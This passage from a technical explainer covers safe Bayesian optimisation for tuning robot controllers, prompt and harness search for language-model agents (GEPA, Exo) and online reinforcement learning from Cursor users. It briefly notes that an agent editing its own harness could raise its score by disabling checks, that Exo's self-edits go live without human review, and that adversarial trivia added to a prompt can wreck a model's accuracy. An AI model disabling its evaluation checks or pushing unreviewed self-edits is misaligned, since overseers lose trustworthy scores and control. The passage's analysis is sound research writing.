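2. Find the possible maximisers, the safe settings that might turn out to be the best. These are the ones whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any setting.
3. Find the possible expanders, the safe settings whose trial might show that further settings are safe.
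4. From the possible maximisers and expanders together, choose the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

The trial's score then updates the model, and the steps begin again. An invented example with a threshold of 0.5 shows how they work:

| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Safe, possibly the best |
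| B | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | Not allowed |
| C | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Safe, possibly the best |
| D | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Safe, but worse than C |

Setting B has the best predicted mean, but SafeOpt isn't allowed to try it because its lower bound is below 0.5. D is allowed but can't be the best, since its upper bound is below C's lower bound. SafeOpt tries A next because A's bounds are 0.4 apart, while C's are only 0.2 apart. If the search ended now, it would return C, the setting with the highest lower bound.

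B may still enter the safe set later. To check whether A is an expander, the optimiser assumes that a trial of A gives its upper bound, 1.0, without noise, and recalculates the other predictions. If the model's errors for A and B have a correlation of 0.5, B's mean rises to 1.5 and its standard deviation falls to 0.35. B's lower bound is then 0.81, so A is an expander. With a correlation of 0.1, B's lower bound would reach only 0.38, so a trial of A could not add B to the safe set.

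SafeOpt's safe set grows outwards from settings that the machine has already tried. If a band of dangerous settings separates the starting point from a better region, SafeOpt will normally not reach that region. Its theoretical guarantee covers only the best setting that a safe search can reach.

The method also becomes slow with more parameters, because it checks every point on a grid. With 100 values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million.

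### The first use in controller tuning

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to apply SafeOpt to controller tuning, using a commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned two gains, which determined how strongly the drone responded to its speed and its distance from a target along one horizontal axis. Separate controllers handled the other directions. In each trial the drone had to move 1 metre, and the score covered 5 seconds of flight. The search range deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to cause a crash.

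The threshold has to be somewhat lower than the starting setting's performance. Otherwise the neighbouring settings, whose predictions are less certain, could never qualify as safe. The researchers also assumed that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could make a large difference, so they gave the surrogate model a short length scale. This is the cautious choice, because each trial then has little effect on the predictions for more distant settings.

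None of the 30 trials fell below the threshold. The first few stayed very close to the starting setting. Later trials spread out, and the last ones clustered around the best gains, which moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its new position.

Thirty trials are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if the true failure rate were almost 10 per cent, 30 independent trials would all succeed about one time in twenty.

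### Why the proven guarantee seldom applies

The value β = 2 gives less protection than it may seem to. If the surrogate model is correct, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Thirty such trials with independent errors would have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe setting. To protect a whole search, the bounds have to hold for every setting and every trial at once. One proven formula for this is

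β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail at some point, R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the surrogate model assumes, and K holds the covariances among the settings tried so far. The remaining quantity, B, is an upper limit on the norm of the true performance function. This norm is a single number that measures the function's size and how rapidly it varies, relative to the chosen kernel. (Mathematicians call it the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm.)

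Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation replaced the proven β with a constant, usually 2, and so lost the guarantee. They also object that engineers have no way to obtain B, the limit on the norm that the proven formula requires. Engineers may know a motor's maximum torque or a sensor's accuracy, but nobody has shown how to turn such knowledge into a value for B.

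In their longer paper, Fiedler and colleagues tested how much this matters. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on every function. They scored performance on a scale from 0 per cent at the safety threshold to 100 per cent at the function's maximum.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs with a violation (%) | Same, on the worst function (%) | Runs that never got started (%) | Final performance (%) |
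|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β = 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
| Proven formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| Proven formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| Proven formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |

The paper's main example, a function on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs violated the threshold, is thus the worst of the 100 functions. The average violation rate of about 4 per cent better represents the effect of a constant β, but it is still far too high for a task in which no trial may fail. A generous guess for B does not solve the problem either, because with B at twice the correct value, more than two thirds of the searches never started.

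The correct norm does not prevent violations if other assumptions are wrong. Violations returned when the surrogate model's length scale was four times too long, because the model predicted similar performance for distant settings. According to Stenger and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues reported in 2019 that badly chosen model settings led to violations.

Stenger and colleagues still find a constant of 2 or 3 in most practical applications. They consider this useful for cautious behaviour, which seems fair, although it does not guarantee safety. Caution can also make the search less effective. In synthetic tests by Menn and colleagues, SafeOpt rarely crashed when its model was correct, but it found settings no better than those from random search.

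### Replacing the norm with a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose a remedy called Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast performance can change as the settings change. It also needs an upper limit E on the noise in any score. After a trial of setting θ with score y, LoSBO adds to the safe set every setting θ′ for which

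y − E − L d(θ, θ′) ≥ J_min

where d is the distance between the two settings. The proof takes two steps. The true performance of θ is at least y − E, and between θ and θ′ it can fall by at most L times the distance. For example, if a trial scores 0.9, with E = 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, every setting within a distance of 0.15 is safe. If L is 4, the distance shrinks to 0.075.

In LoSBO, the surrogate model affects only which of the safe settings the optimiser tries. A poor model can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so engineers can freely adjust β. In the simulations, LoSBO had no safety violations, failed to start in 0.02 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9 per cent, better than any version of SafeOpt.

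These results depend on L and E being right. The researchers knew the true functions, so they could set L 10 per cent above the steepest slope. An engineer would have to derive L from physics or a detailed simulator. Estimating it from trials is circular, because keeping those trials safe already requires L. There may also be no valid noise limit E, since normally distributed noise has no maximum. LoSBO has not been proven to explore well, although Fiedler and colleagues saw no case in which it failed to.

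A slope may be no easier to bound than a norm, though it is easier to picture. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) consider the two about equally hard to estimate. They describe a simple system that multiplies its error by a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the error shrinks about 22,000-fold if a = 0.9999 and grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001.

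At the edge of stability, a tiny change in settings can make performance collapse. A Lipschitz constant L large enough to account for this collapse would allow only very small steps, while a value that fits the stable region gives no protection at the edge. This is probably the most serious practical weakness of the Lipschitz approach.

Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm from the trials. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the scores so far, and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as the estimate. It can also do this separately for small regions around tested settings, so that rapid changes in a distant, unsafe region don't restrict the search unnecessarily. In a simulated check, the estimate was too low in 2 of 200 cases. On a real pendulum, the algorithm tuned two values of the balancing controller in 30 iterations, and every trial was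 safe.

This reply to the criticism also holds only if the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the distribution that produced the artificial functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to nature's distribution, so the method still needs an assumption about the norm, though a different one. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues the work on estimating the norm from samples.

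Noise can also lead safe tuning algorithms to try unsafe settings. Classic algorithms did so in a synthetic test in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), where the noise was occasionally very large and its typical size varied between settings. New bounds that allow for such noise prevented this. The same method also safely tuned a controller for a Franka robot.

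### When the safe set moves

All these methods assume that the machine stays the same during the search. If the machine drifts, a setting that was safe last week may cause a crash today, but its old scores will still count as evidence that it is safe. LoSBO's rule is an extreme case because it adds settings to the safe set but never removes any.

Time-varying Bayesian optimisation handles outdated scores either by building an assumption about the rate of change into the surrogate model, so that old trials gradually count for less, or by deleting old data. Engineers often don't know how the system changes, but when they do, Stenger and colleagues expect the first approach to work better.

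Gradual forgetting can remove a setting from the safe set even if nothing bad has happened. Suppose a setting scored 0.9 in a noise-free trial, the safety threshold is 0.5, and the model's prior mean and standard deviation are both 0.3. Straight after the trial, the lower bound, set two standard deviations below the predicted mean, is 0.9. When the correlation between the setting's performance then and now falls to 0.9, the model predicts 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the lower bound is 0.58. At a correlation of 0.8, the lower bound is 0.42 and the setting leaves the safe set.

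*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) combines a model of this kind with SafeOpt and proves that the search comes close to the best reachable setting once the changes stop. But if the engine doesn't retest its settings often enough, the safe set can become empty. The system then needs a setting whose safety doesn't depend on the surrogate model.

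### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) presents Event-Triggered SafeOpt, an algorithm built around a backup controller, which is typically a robust but mediocre setting from the manufacturer. The algorithm is for systems that change abruptly but not often, and it needs no sensor to measure what has changed.

The algorithm starts from the backup controller and explores with SafeOpt for a fixed number of rounds. It then keeps using the setting with the best predicted performance. After every round, in both phases, it compares the score Ĵ with the prediction and reports a change if

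|Ĵ − μ(θ)| > √ρ σ(θ) + √ρ σ_n

Here σ(θ) is the uncertainty of the prediction and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise. The factor ρ equals 2 ln(2c/δ), where δ sets the accepted risk of a false alarm and c grows with the number of rounds since the last restart.

Because c keeps growing, this trigger becomes less sensitive and could miss late changes. In their tests, the researchers therefore used a tighter version that multiplies the first term on the right by ¾ and the second by ¼. It detects changes sooner, but the proven false-alarm rate no longer applies to it.

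When the trigger fires, the algorithm discards all data except the latest score and flies with the backup controller. The backup's new score sets a new safety threshold, and exploration restarts from there. This resembles rolling back a software release, except that the search then continues under the new conditions.

The safety proof needs two assumptions:

- The backup controller, along with settings very close to it, is safe under all conditions that may occur.
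- The trigger detects every change that matters, and the setting in use when the change happens does not cause a failure under the new conditions.

The second assumption is more doubtful. The trigger can react only after a round produces a score, so the drone has to survive at least one round with a setting chosen for the old conditions.

Detection is also weakest during exploration, when SafeOpt by design chooses settings whose performance is uncertain. If the noise level is 0.016, as on the real drone, and √ρ is 4, the tighter trigger fires at a deviation of 0.17 when the prediction uncertainty is 0.05, but only at 0.62 when the uncertainty is 0.2. On this scale the backup controller scores about −1, so a large loss of performance could go unnoticed.

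Holzapfel and colleagues tested the algorithm by tuning four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter. They compared the algorithm with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout and one that stopped exploring after a fixed number of rounds. The most severe change weakened the separate controller that keeps the drone level, which has the same effect as an error in the drone's assumed moment of inertia.

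The version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 simulated runs with that controller's gains reduced to 65 per cent. Neither Event-Triggered SafeOpt nor the version that had stopped exploring crashed. The main danger was evidently continuing to explore using outdated scores.

On the real drone, the researchers reduced the gains to 40 per cent. The drone crashed twice in ten attempts with each version of SafeOpt, and not at all with Event-Triggered SafeOpt. These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference by themselves, but they agree with the simulation.

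The trigger also restarted the algorithm for an important change but not for a harmless one. The algorithm did not restart when the flight path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass at the same height, which hardly affected performance. It did restart when the new path included climbs and descents, and it then found better gains than the other methods did. Battery life limited the real tests to between 16 and 20 rounds, so they provide little evidence about slow wear over months.

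For systems that might fail during the first round after a change, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest borrowing from GoSafe, a related algorithm that can switch to a backup controller mid-episode. Another option is a safety filter, which checks each action and, if it would be dangerous, changes it just enough to make it safe.

Schoellig and colleagues added such a filter to a simulated cart that was learning to swing up and balance a pole while staying within a set stretch of track. The cart stayed inside the limits throughout training, and the agent reached a high score in fewer trials than it did without the filter. Filters of this type usually rely on a model of the machine, which SafeOpt does not need.

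## Searching for better instructions and tools for language-model agents

SafeOpt relies on similar settings performing similarly, but a small edit to a language-model agent's instruction, such as adding the word "not", can reverse its meaning. Engineers therefore use a language model to read a record of what the agent did and rewrite the instruction.

The search keeps the weights of the agent's own model fixed and changes the harness, which is everything around the model. The harness includes the instructions, stored examples, tool descriptions, and the program that assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. Some searches also change which model the agent uses.

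### One round of GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search algorithm for prompts, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. The engineer supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks, a limit on the number of runs, and a scoring function that returns a written comment with each score. The comment might list the documents that the agent failed to find, or repeat a compiler's error message. GEPA splits the tasks into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a validation set, which it uses only to compare candidates. It then takes these steps:

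1. Run the starting prompt on every validation task and record the scores.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
3. If the agent uses several prompts, choose the one whose turn it is to change.
4. Run the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks (three in the original experiments) and save the traces, which include the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
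5. Give a language model the prompt, traces, scores and comments, and ask for a better prompt.
6. Run the new version on the same batch. If the score has not improved, discard it and go back to step 2.
7. Otherwise, add the new version to the pool and run it on every validation task.
8. Repeat from step 2 until the runs are used up, then return the candidate with the best average validation score.

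In step 2, GEPA treats each validation task as a separate objective and keeps the members of the Pareto set (the best compromises) that have the top score on at least one task. It then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that candidate has the top score. GEPA selects candidates this way because a search that always chooses the best candidate so far tends to get stuck on one idea.

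Take an invented refund agent with this instruction:

> Help customers with refunds. Follow the refund policy.

In one trace, the refund tool timed out, the agent called it again, and the customer got the money twice. The scoring function's comment describes the double payment, and the language model adds two sentences:

> If the refund tool times out, check the order's refund status before trying again. Tell the customer the refund is complete only after the status confirms it.

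The new version does better on the batch, so GEPA runs it on all 20 validation tasks.

| Validation tasks | Passed with old instruction | Passed with new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds (10) | 9 | 9 |
| Tool time-outs (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Requests after the deadline (5) | 3 | 2 |
| All (20) | 13 | 16 |

Suppose the new instruction fails only one task that the old one passed, a late request. That task is enough to keep the old instruction in the pool. Counting ties, the old instruction has the top score on 16 tasks and the new one on 19, so the next edit starts from the new one with probability 19/35, or 54 per cent.

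This selection rule seems to matter a lot. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always editing the best candidate raised it by 6.1.

### Fewer runs than reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights by comparing the scores of several attempts at the same task. GRPO had 24,000 runs on each benchmark. The scores are percentages on held-out tasks with Qwen3 8B.

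| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's run budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact constraints on the answer) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
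| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. With GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model whose weights users cannot change, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that chooses instructions and examples by Bayesian optimisation, reached 58.7. GEPA's searches with this model cost $86 in total.

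The comparison with reinforcement learning is less decisive than the averages suggest. After GRPO training, the model did slightly worse on IFBench than before, so GRPO's settings may have been poor. Agrawal and colleagues chose those settings by hand after trying several values, and in most tests GRPO trained only a small add-on to the network. Training the whole network on HoVer left a similar gap. On AIME, GRPO scored 6 points higher than prompt editing. The results do support the view that editing prompts can be a good first attempt when runs are expensive.

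GEPA's advantage probably comes from the written comments, since a score of 0.4 doesn't show what went wrong. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, using an agent that writes reports with citations. GEPA raised the agent's score on unseen topics by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the comments covered each aspect of citation quality separately, but the score fell by 0.021 when the feedback was reduced to one number. Each figure is an average of only two searches.

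### How much of the gain survives on new tasks

In the main experiment by Lumer and colleagues, GEPA searched for prompts using 24 feedback tasks and 24 validation tasks. The best prompt from the first search raised the validation score by 0.202, but raised the score on 500 tasks about other topics by 0.079. Two further searches produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 tasks. The improvement is therefore real, but reporting only the first search's validation gain would have overstated it by a factor of 2.6.

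Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of questions from the feedback set with their answers. This copying is not very surprising, since GEPA's published prompt for the rewriting model includes an instruction to add specialised facts about the task. The copied answers are unlikely to explain the inflated validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the feedback tasks. They did not help much even on the feedback questions themselves, where the gain was 0.090. Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflation to choosing a winner by noisy scores on few tasks, which also inflates the score of the best setting in a controller search.

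Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for this effect. If none of k candidates is truly better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear better by about

(σ_Δ/√n) √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of validation tasks and σ_Δ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the candidate's score and the starting prompt's. For the refund agent, n is 20 and σ_Δ is 0.48. If the new instruction were the best of five candidates, the formula would give 19 percentage points, more than the observed gain of 15. The formula runs high for so few candidates, but even the exact figure for five independent ones, about 12 points, is uncomfortably close.

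Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA with two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On 250 held-out mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent with DeepSeek and from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent with Qwen. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from writing answers in the form that the scoring program expected, such as exact values instead of decimals, which is useful only if users want the same form.

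GEPA improved neither model on HotpotQA, where the original study had reported gains of 20 points or more. But the agent in the original study had to search for the documents, while Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs that included the right ones. Their starting prompt already scored about 82 per cent of the maximum, so a better instruction could raise the score less.

The same study also tested SkillOpt, which edits a separate document of advice and accepts an edit only if the score on a selection set improves. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the selection score rose from 0.62 to 0.78, but the held-out score fell from 0.82 to 0.79. The gain on the selection set was about twice the noise that the formula gave for the same optimiser with DeepSeek, so even a gain that passes such a threshold still needs to be checked on held-out data.

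*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse failure, in which GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent after a search with 30 training examples, compared with 62.4 per cent for the original prompt. The test had only 50 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 28 points.

### Evaluation costs and growing instructions

GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a smaller validation set as one way to reduce the number of runs, but halving the set increases selection noise by about 40 per cent. Validating fewer candidates avoids this problem. The variants of GEPA in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) ran 20 full validations, compared with 30 for GEPA, and one or another of them scored best in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark.

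The search often costs less than running the agent afterwards. For the research agent, the search used roughly 40 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). The winning prompt then added about 47,000 tokens to every query, partly because the agent retrieved more material. At that rate, the extra running cost exceeds that of the search after about 850 queries, although Lumer and colleagues measured only six queries per prompt.

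Instructions tend to grow because the rewriting model more readily adds a rule for each failure than removes one. One of the research agent's two prompts grew from 679 words to 2,536 in the winning version. A later candidate, in which that prompt reached 3,261 words, scored lower. In the mathematics test with Qwen, GEPA's longer prompt increased total token use by 63 per cent but produced answers 31 per cent faster, so an engineer has to measure both time and tokens.

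Irrelevant text in a prompt can make a model less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions that lower the score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 per cent. The model ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

Lumer and colleagues deleted the copied answers from the winning prompt and kept only the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 held-out tasks, the shorter prompt retained 57 per cent of the gain, and its difference from the full prompt could be due to chance. They conclude that a practitioner could write down these rules and skip the search. But the rules came from the search, so the test does not show that anyone would have thought of them without it.

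### Searching the whole harness

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the search beyond prompts in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their system edits a coding agent's system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps), skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. It cannot change the scoring program, the run records or the model's settings. Without these restrictions, it could raise the score by disabling the checks or giving the model more time to reason.

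The agent started with a single tool for running shell commands. In each round, it attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, at least twice. One language-model agent wrote a report on the causes of success and failure, and another edited the harness. The second agent also predicted which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. The system checked these predictions against the next round's results and reversed edits that had not worked.

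After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate had risen from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built harness, scored 71.9. However, the 77.0 is probably too high, because it is the best result from several rounds and was measured on the same 89 tasks that guided the search. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, the new harness solved 75.6 per cent and the original 75.2, a difference of two tasks. The new harness also used 12 per cent fewer tokens.

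Lin and colleagues also added the new components to the original harness one at a time. Memory alone, a set of 12 lessons, raised the score to 75.3 per cent. The new tools raised it to 73.0 and the middleware to 71.9, but the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4. The gains were not additive, partly because several components made the agent repeat the same final checks. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3 per cent with memory alone and 53.3 per cent with the full harness.

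The editing agent correctly predicted 51 per cent of the tasks that its edits fixed, about five times as many as random guessing would have, but only 11 per cent of those they broke. A written justification for an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit is safe.

### Moving an edit to another model

The finished harness from Lin and colleagues raised the success rates of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, although they say that a harness tuned for one model often underperforms with another. With GPT-5.4, the model used in the search, the gain was 7.3 points at the original level of reasoning effort but only 2.3 points at both a lower and a higher level. These tests reused the 89 tasks from the search, so they show that the edits carry over to other models but not whether they carry over to other tasks.

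Prompts can also transfer between models. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

The clearest case of harm comes from Merge, an optional step in GEPA that combines prompts from different branches of the search. Merge raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 1.1 points but lowered Qwen's by 2.5. On IFBench, it lowered Qwen's score from 38.6 to 28.2 per cent, well below the score with the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they used Merge at the wrong time for Qwen, since they had kept the same settings for both models.

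The search can also include the choice of model, as in Agent Optimizer, a component of Microsoft's Foundry service. As Microsoft described it in November 2026, Agent Optimizer searches over instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models, while other parts of the service handle monitoring and release. One language model uses the baseline results to write new configurations, a second scores the agent's responses against written criteria, and the software ranks the configurations.

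Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* compares this to tuning a learning algorithm's settings. In both cases, the result depends on the evaluation. The three tasks and 12 criteria in the built-in example from Microsoft's *Quickstart optimize hosted agent* are enough to check that the software runs but far too few to rank candidates reliably. Microsoft's *Optimize agent targets* warns that if the scoring model is missing, every score is zero, with no error message.

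### Changing the harness during work

All these searches finish before the new version reaches users. Two systems from 2026 instead adjust the harness while the agent works.

*openJiuwen* (2026), from a team at Huawei, describes a harness for coding agents that makes four kinds of adjustment. It compresses or removes old material from the model's context, reports programming errors to the model after each relevant code change, judges whether the task is complete, and stores lessons from each task for later use. The model's weights stay fixed, and the prompt and available tools were also fixed in each test.

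On SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5, openJiuwen solved 82.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 79.2 for the best earlier systems on the same model, but it used high reasoning effort and they used medium. In a simpler harness, the same increase in effort raised the score from 74.4 to 76.8 per cent, so the extra effort could account for much of openJiuwen's lead. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Fable 5, openJiuwen scored 84.0 per cent and Claude Code 83.8, a difference within the margin of error. The Huawei team did not test the harness with its adaptive parts switched off, so the effect of those parts is unknown.

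*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite its own harness code during a task. The agent can change its tools, its prompts, how it assembles context, and its rules for deciding when to improve itself. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent cannot alter the record of past events, the storage for passwords or the program that activates new code.

Exo was compared with the same starting harness without self-editing, which makes the effect of self-editing easier to isolate. The AppWorld benchmark contains requests involving everyday apps, SREGym contains faults in live online services, and Continual Learning Bench contains software repairs.

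| Measure | Without self-editing | Exo |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| AppWorld: cost per held-out task | $0.36 | $0.14 |
| AppWorld: total cost, including learning | $57.36 | $32.70 |
| SREGym: median time to diagnose a fault | 81 s | 53 s |
| Continual Learning Bench: cost per repair, including learning | $0.51 | $0.44 |

Exo made the agent cheaper and faster, with about the same accuracy. On AppWorld, for example, it built a tool that fetched the documentation for several apps in one call. In one of the three AppWorld runs, the savings had covered the cost of the edits by the ninth task. But the held-out tasks were variants of the 50 scenarios the agent had practised on, which favours reusable tools.

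The savings disappeared when tasks did not repeat. In an online role-playing game where every quest is different, Exo cost 28 cents per quest point, compared with 24 for Codex and 21 for Pi, another coding agent. The savings also depended on the model. With GPT-5 mini on AppWorld, Exo made few edits and never reused its new tools on held-out tasks, and its cost and pass rate were about the same as without self-editing.

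By default, the program that activates new code checks only that the code builds, so an edit that builds but leads to worse decisions takes effect immediately, in the middle of someone's task. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter checks, such as trials in a copy of the environment or approval by a person, but these would make each edit take more work.

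## Updating a deployed model's weights from live feedback

Editing an agent's harness does not remove weaknesses in its model. An engineer can also update the model's weights, using users' reactions as the score. Engineers cannot read a trace and correct the weights by hand, because a single weight seldom has a meaning that a person could state. The update therefore needs a numerical rule, usually the policy gradient.

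### The policy gradient

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and software draws one of them at random. These probabilities form the policy π(a|s), the chance of action a in situation s. A policy gradient method lets the model act, records the reward, and changes the weights so that actions with better results than usual become more likely and those with worse results less likely. The direction of the change is

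E[∇ log π(a|s)(R − b)]

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of the chosen action. R is the reward for that action, and b is a baseline, often the average reward in similar situations. E is an average over situations and the actions the policy draws in them.

The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward. In a given situation s, the expected reward is the sum of π(a|s)R over all actions a, so its gradient is the sum of R∇π(a|s). Since ∇π equals π∇ log π, this sum is the average of R∇ log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. The engine can estimate that average from recorded actions and rewards, without a model of how users decide.

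Subtracting b does not change the estimate's average, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so their gradients add up to zero. But it can make the estimate much less noisy. If every reward were 10 points higher, the best policy would be the same, but without a baseline the engine would reinforce every action it drew, good or bad. A baseline near 10 removes this effect.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

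Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simple example from Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Suppose the company wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

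0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward from showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 0.25. With a reward of A for acceptance and a penalty of C for rejection, the threshold is C/(A + C), so it would be 0.5 if A and C were equal. Engineers choose these values to weigh the benefit of a useful suggestion against the annoyance of an unwanted one, and the model learns which suggestions meet the threshold. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code and suggest more.

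The same example shows why the method needs so much data. Suppose that in some situation the model shows its suggestion half the time, users accept 40 per cent of those it shows, b is zero, and the only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of showing the suggestion. An accepted suggestion then contributes 0.375 to the gradient estimate, a rejected one −0.125 and a withheld one nothing. The average is 0.0375, which correctly makes showing more likely, but the standard deviation of a single contribution is about 0.18. It takes roughly 2,200 decisions to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the average. If users accept only 26 per cent, barely above the threshold, it takes about 385,000.

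A withheld suggestion also gives no information about whether the user would have accepted it. If the model stops making some kind of suggestion, the feedback can't show that users have since come to want it. The policy has to stay somewhat random for learning to continue.

A simpler way to suppress bad suggestions is to use a separate filter. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot had a filter with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It skipped any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor trained the main model instead, because that model already contained a much richer representation of the code.

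### Why the data must be fresh

The policy gradient is an average over actions drawn from the current policy, which are called on-policy data. Once the engine updates the weights, the actions already in its log come from a slightly different policy, so a plain average over them is no longer correct.

Suppose the model in the example now shows its suggestion 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. The correct gradient is 0.0135, but a plain average over the old log gives 0.0075 because the log contains too many withheld suggestions. The engine can correct this by weighting each logged action by its new probability divided by its old one. The weights are 1.8 for showing and 0.2 for withholding.

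This correction works well for small changes and single decisions. A coding agent's response, however, consists of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the ratios for each token multiply. If the new model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability only 5 per cent higher than the old model did, the response's weight is about 17,000, and a few such responses can dominate the whole estimate. Weighting also cannot supply the reward for a response that the old model never gave.

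Cursor releases each new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users and collects fresh data from it. A cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours is practical for Tab, its code-suggestion tool, because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and users accept or ignore each suggestion almost at once.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If that increase is relative and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30 per cent, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 30 per cent.

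Jackson and colleagues do not report the actual acceptance rates, the number of users in the comparison, or a margin of error. They also compare two finished models, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain depended on updating every two hours, and how much a single round of training on the same reward would have achieved.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for longer work, in which an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer fairly well, but that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate. In March 2026 they described training on real users' reactions instead, in a cycle of about five hours:

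1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond to its work.
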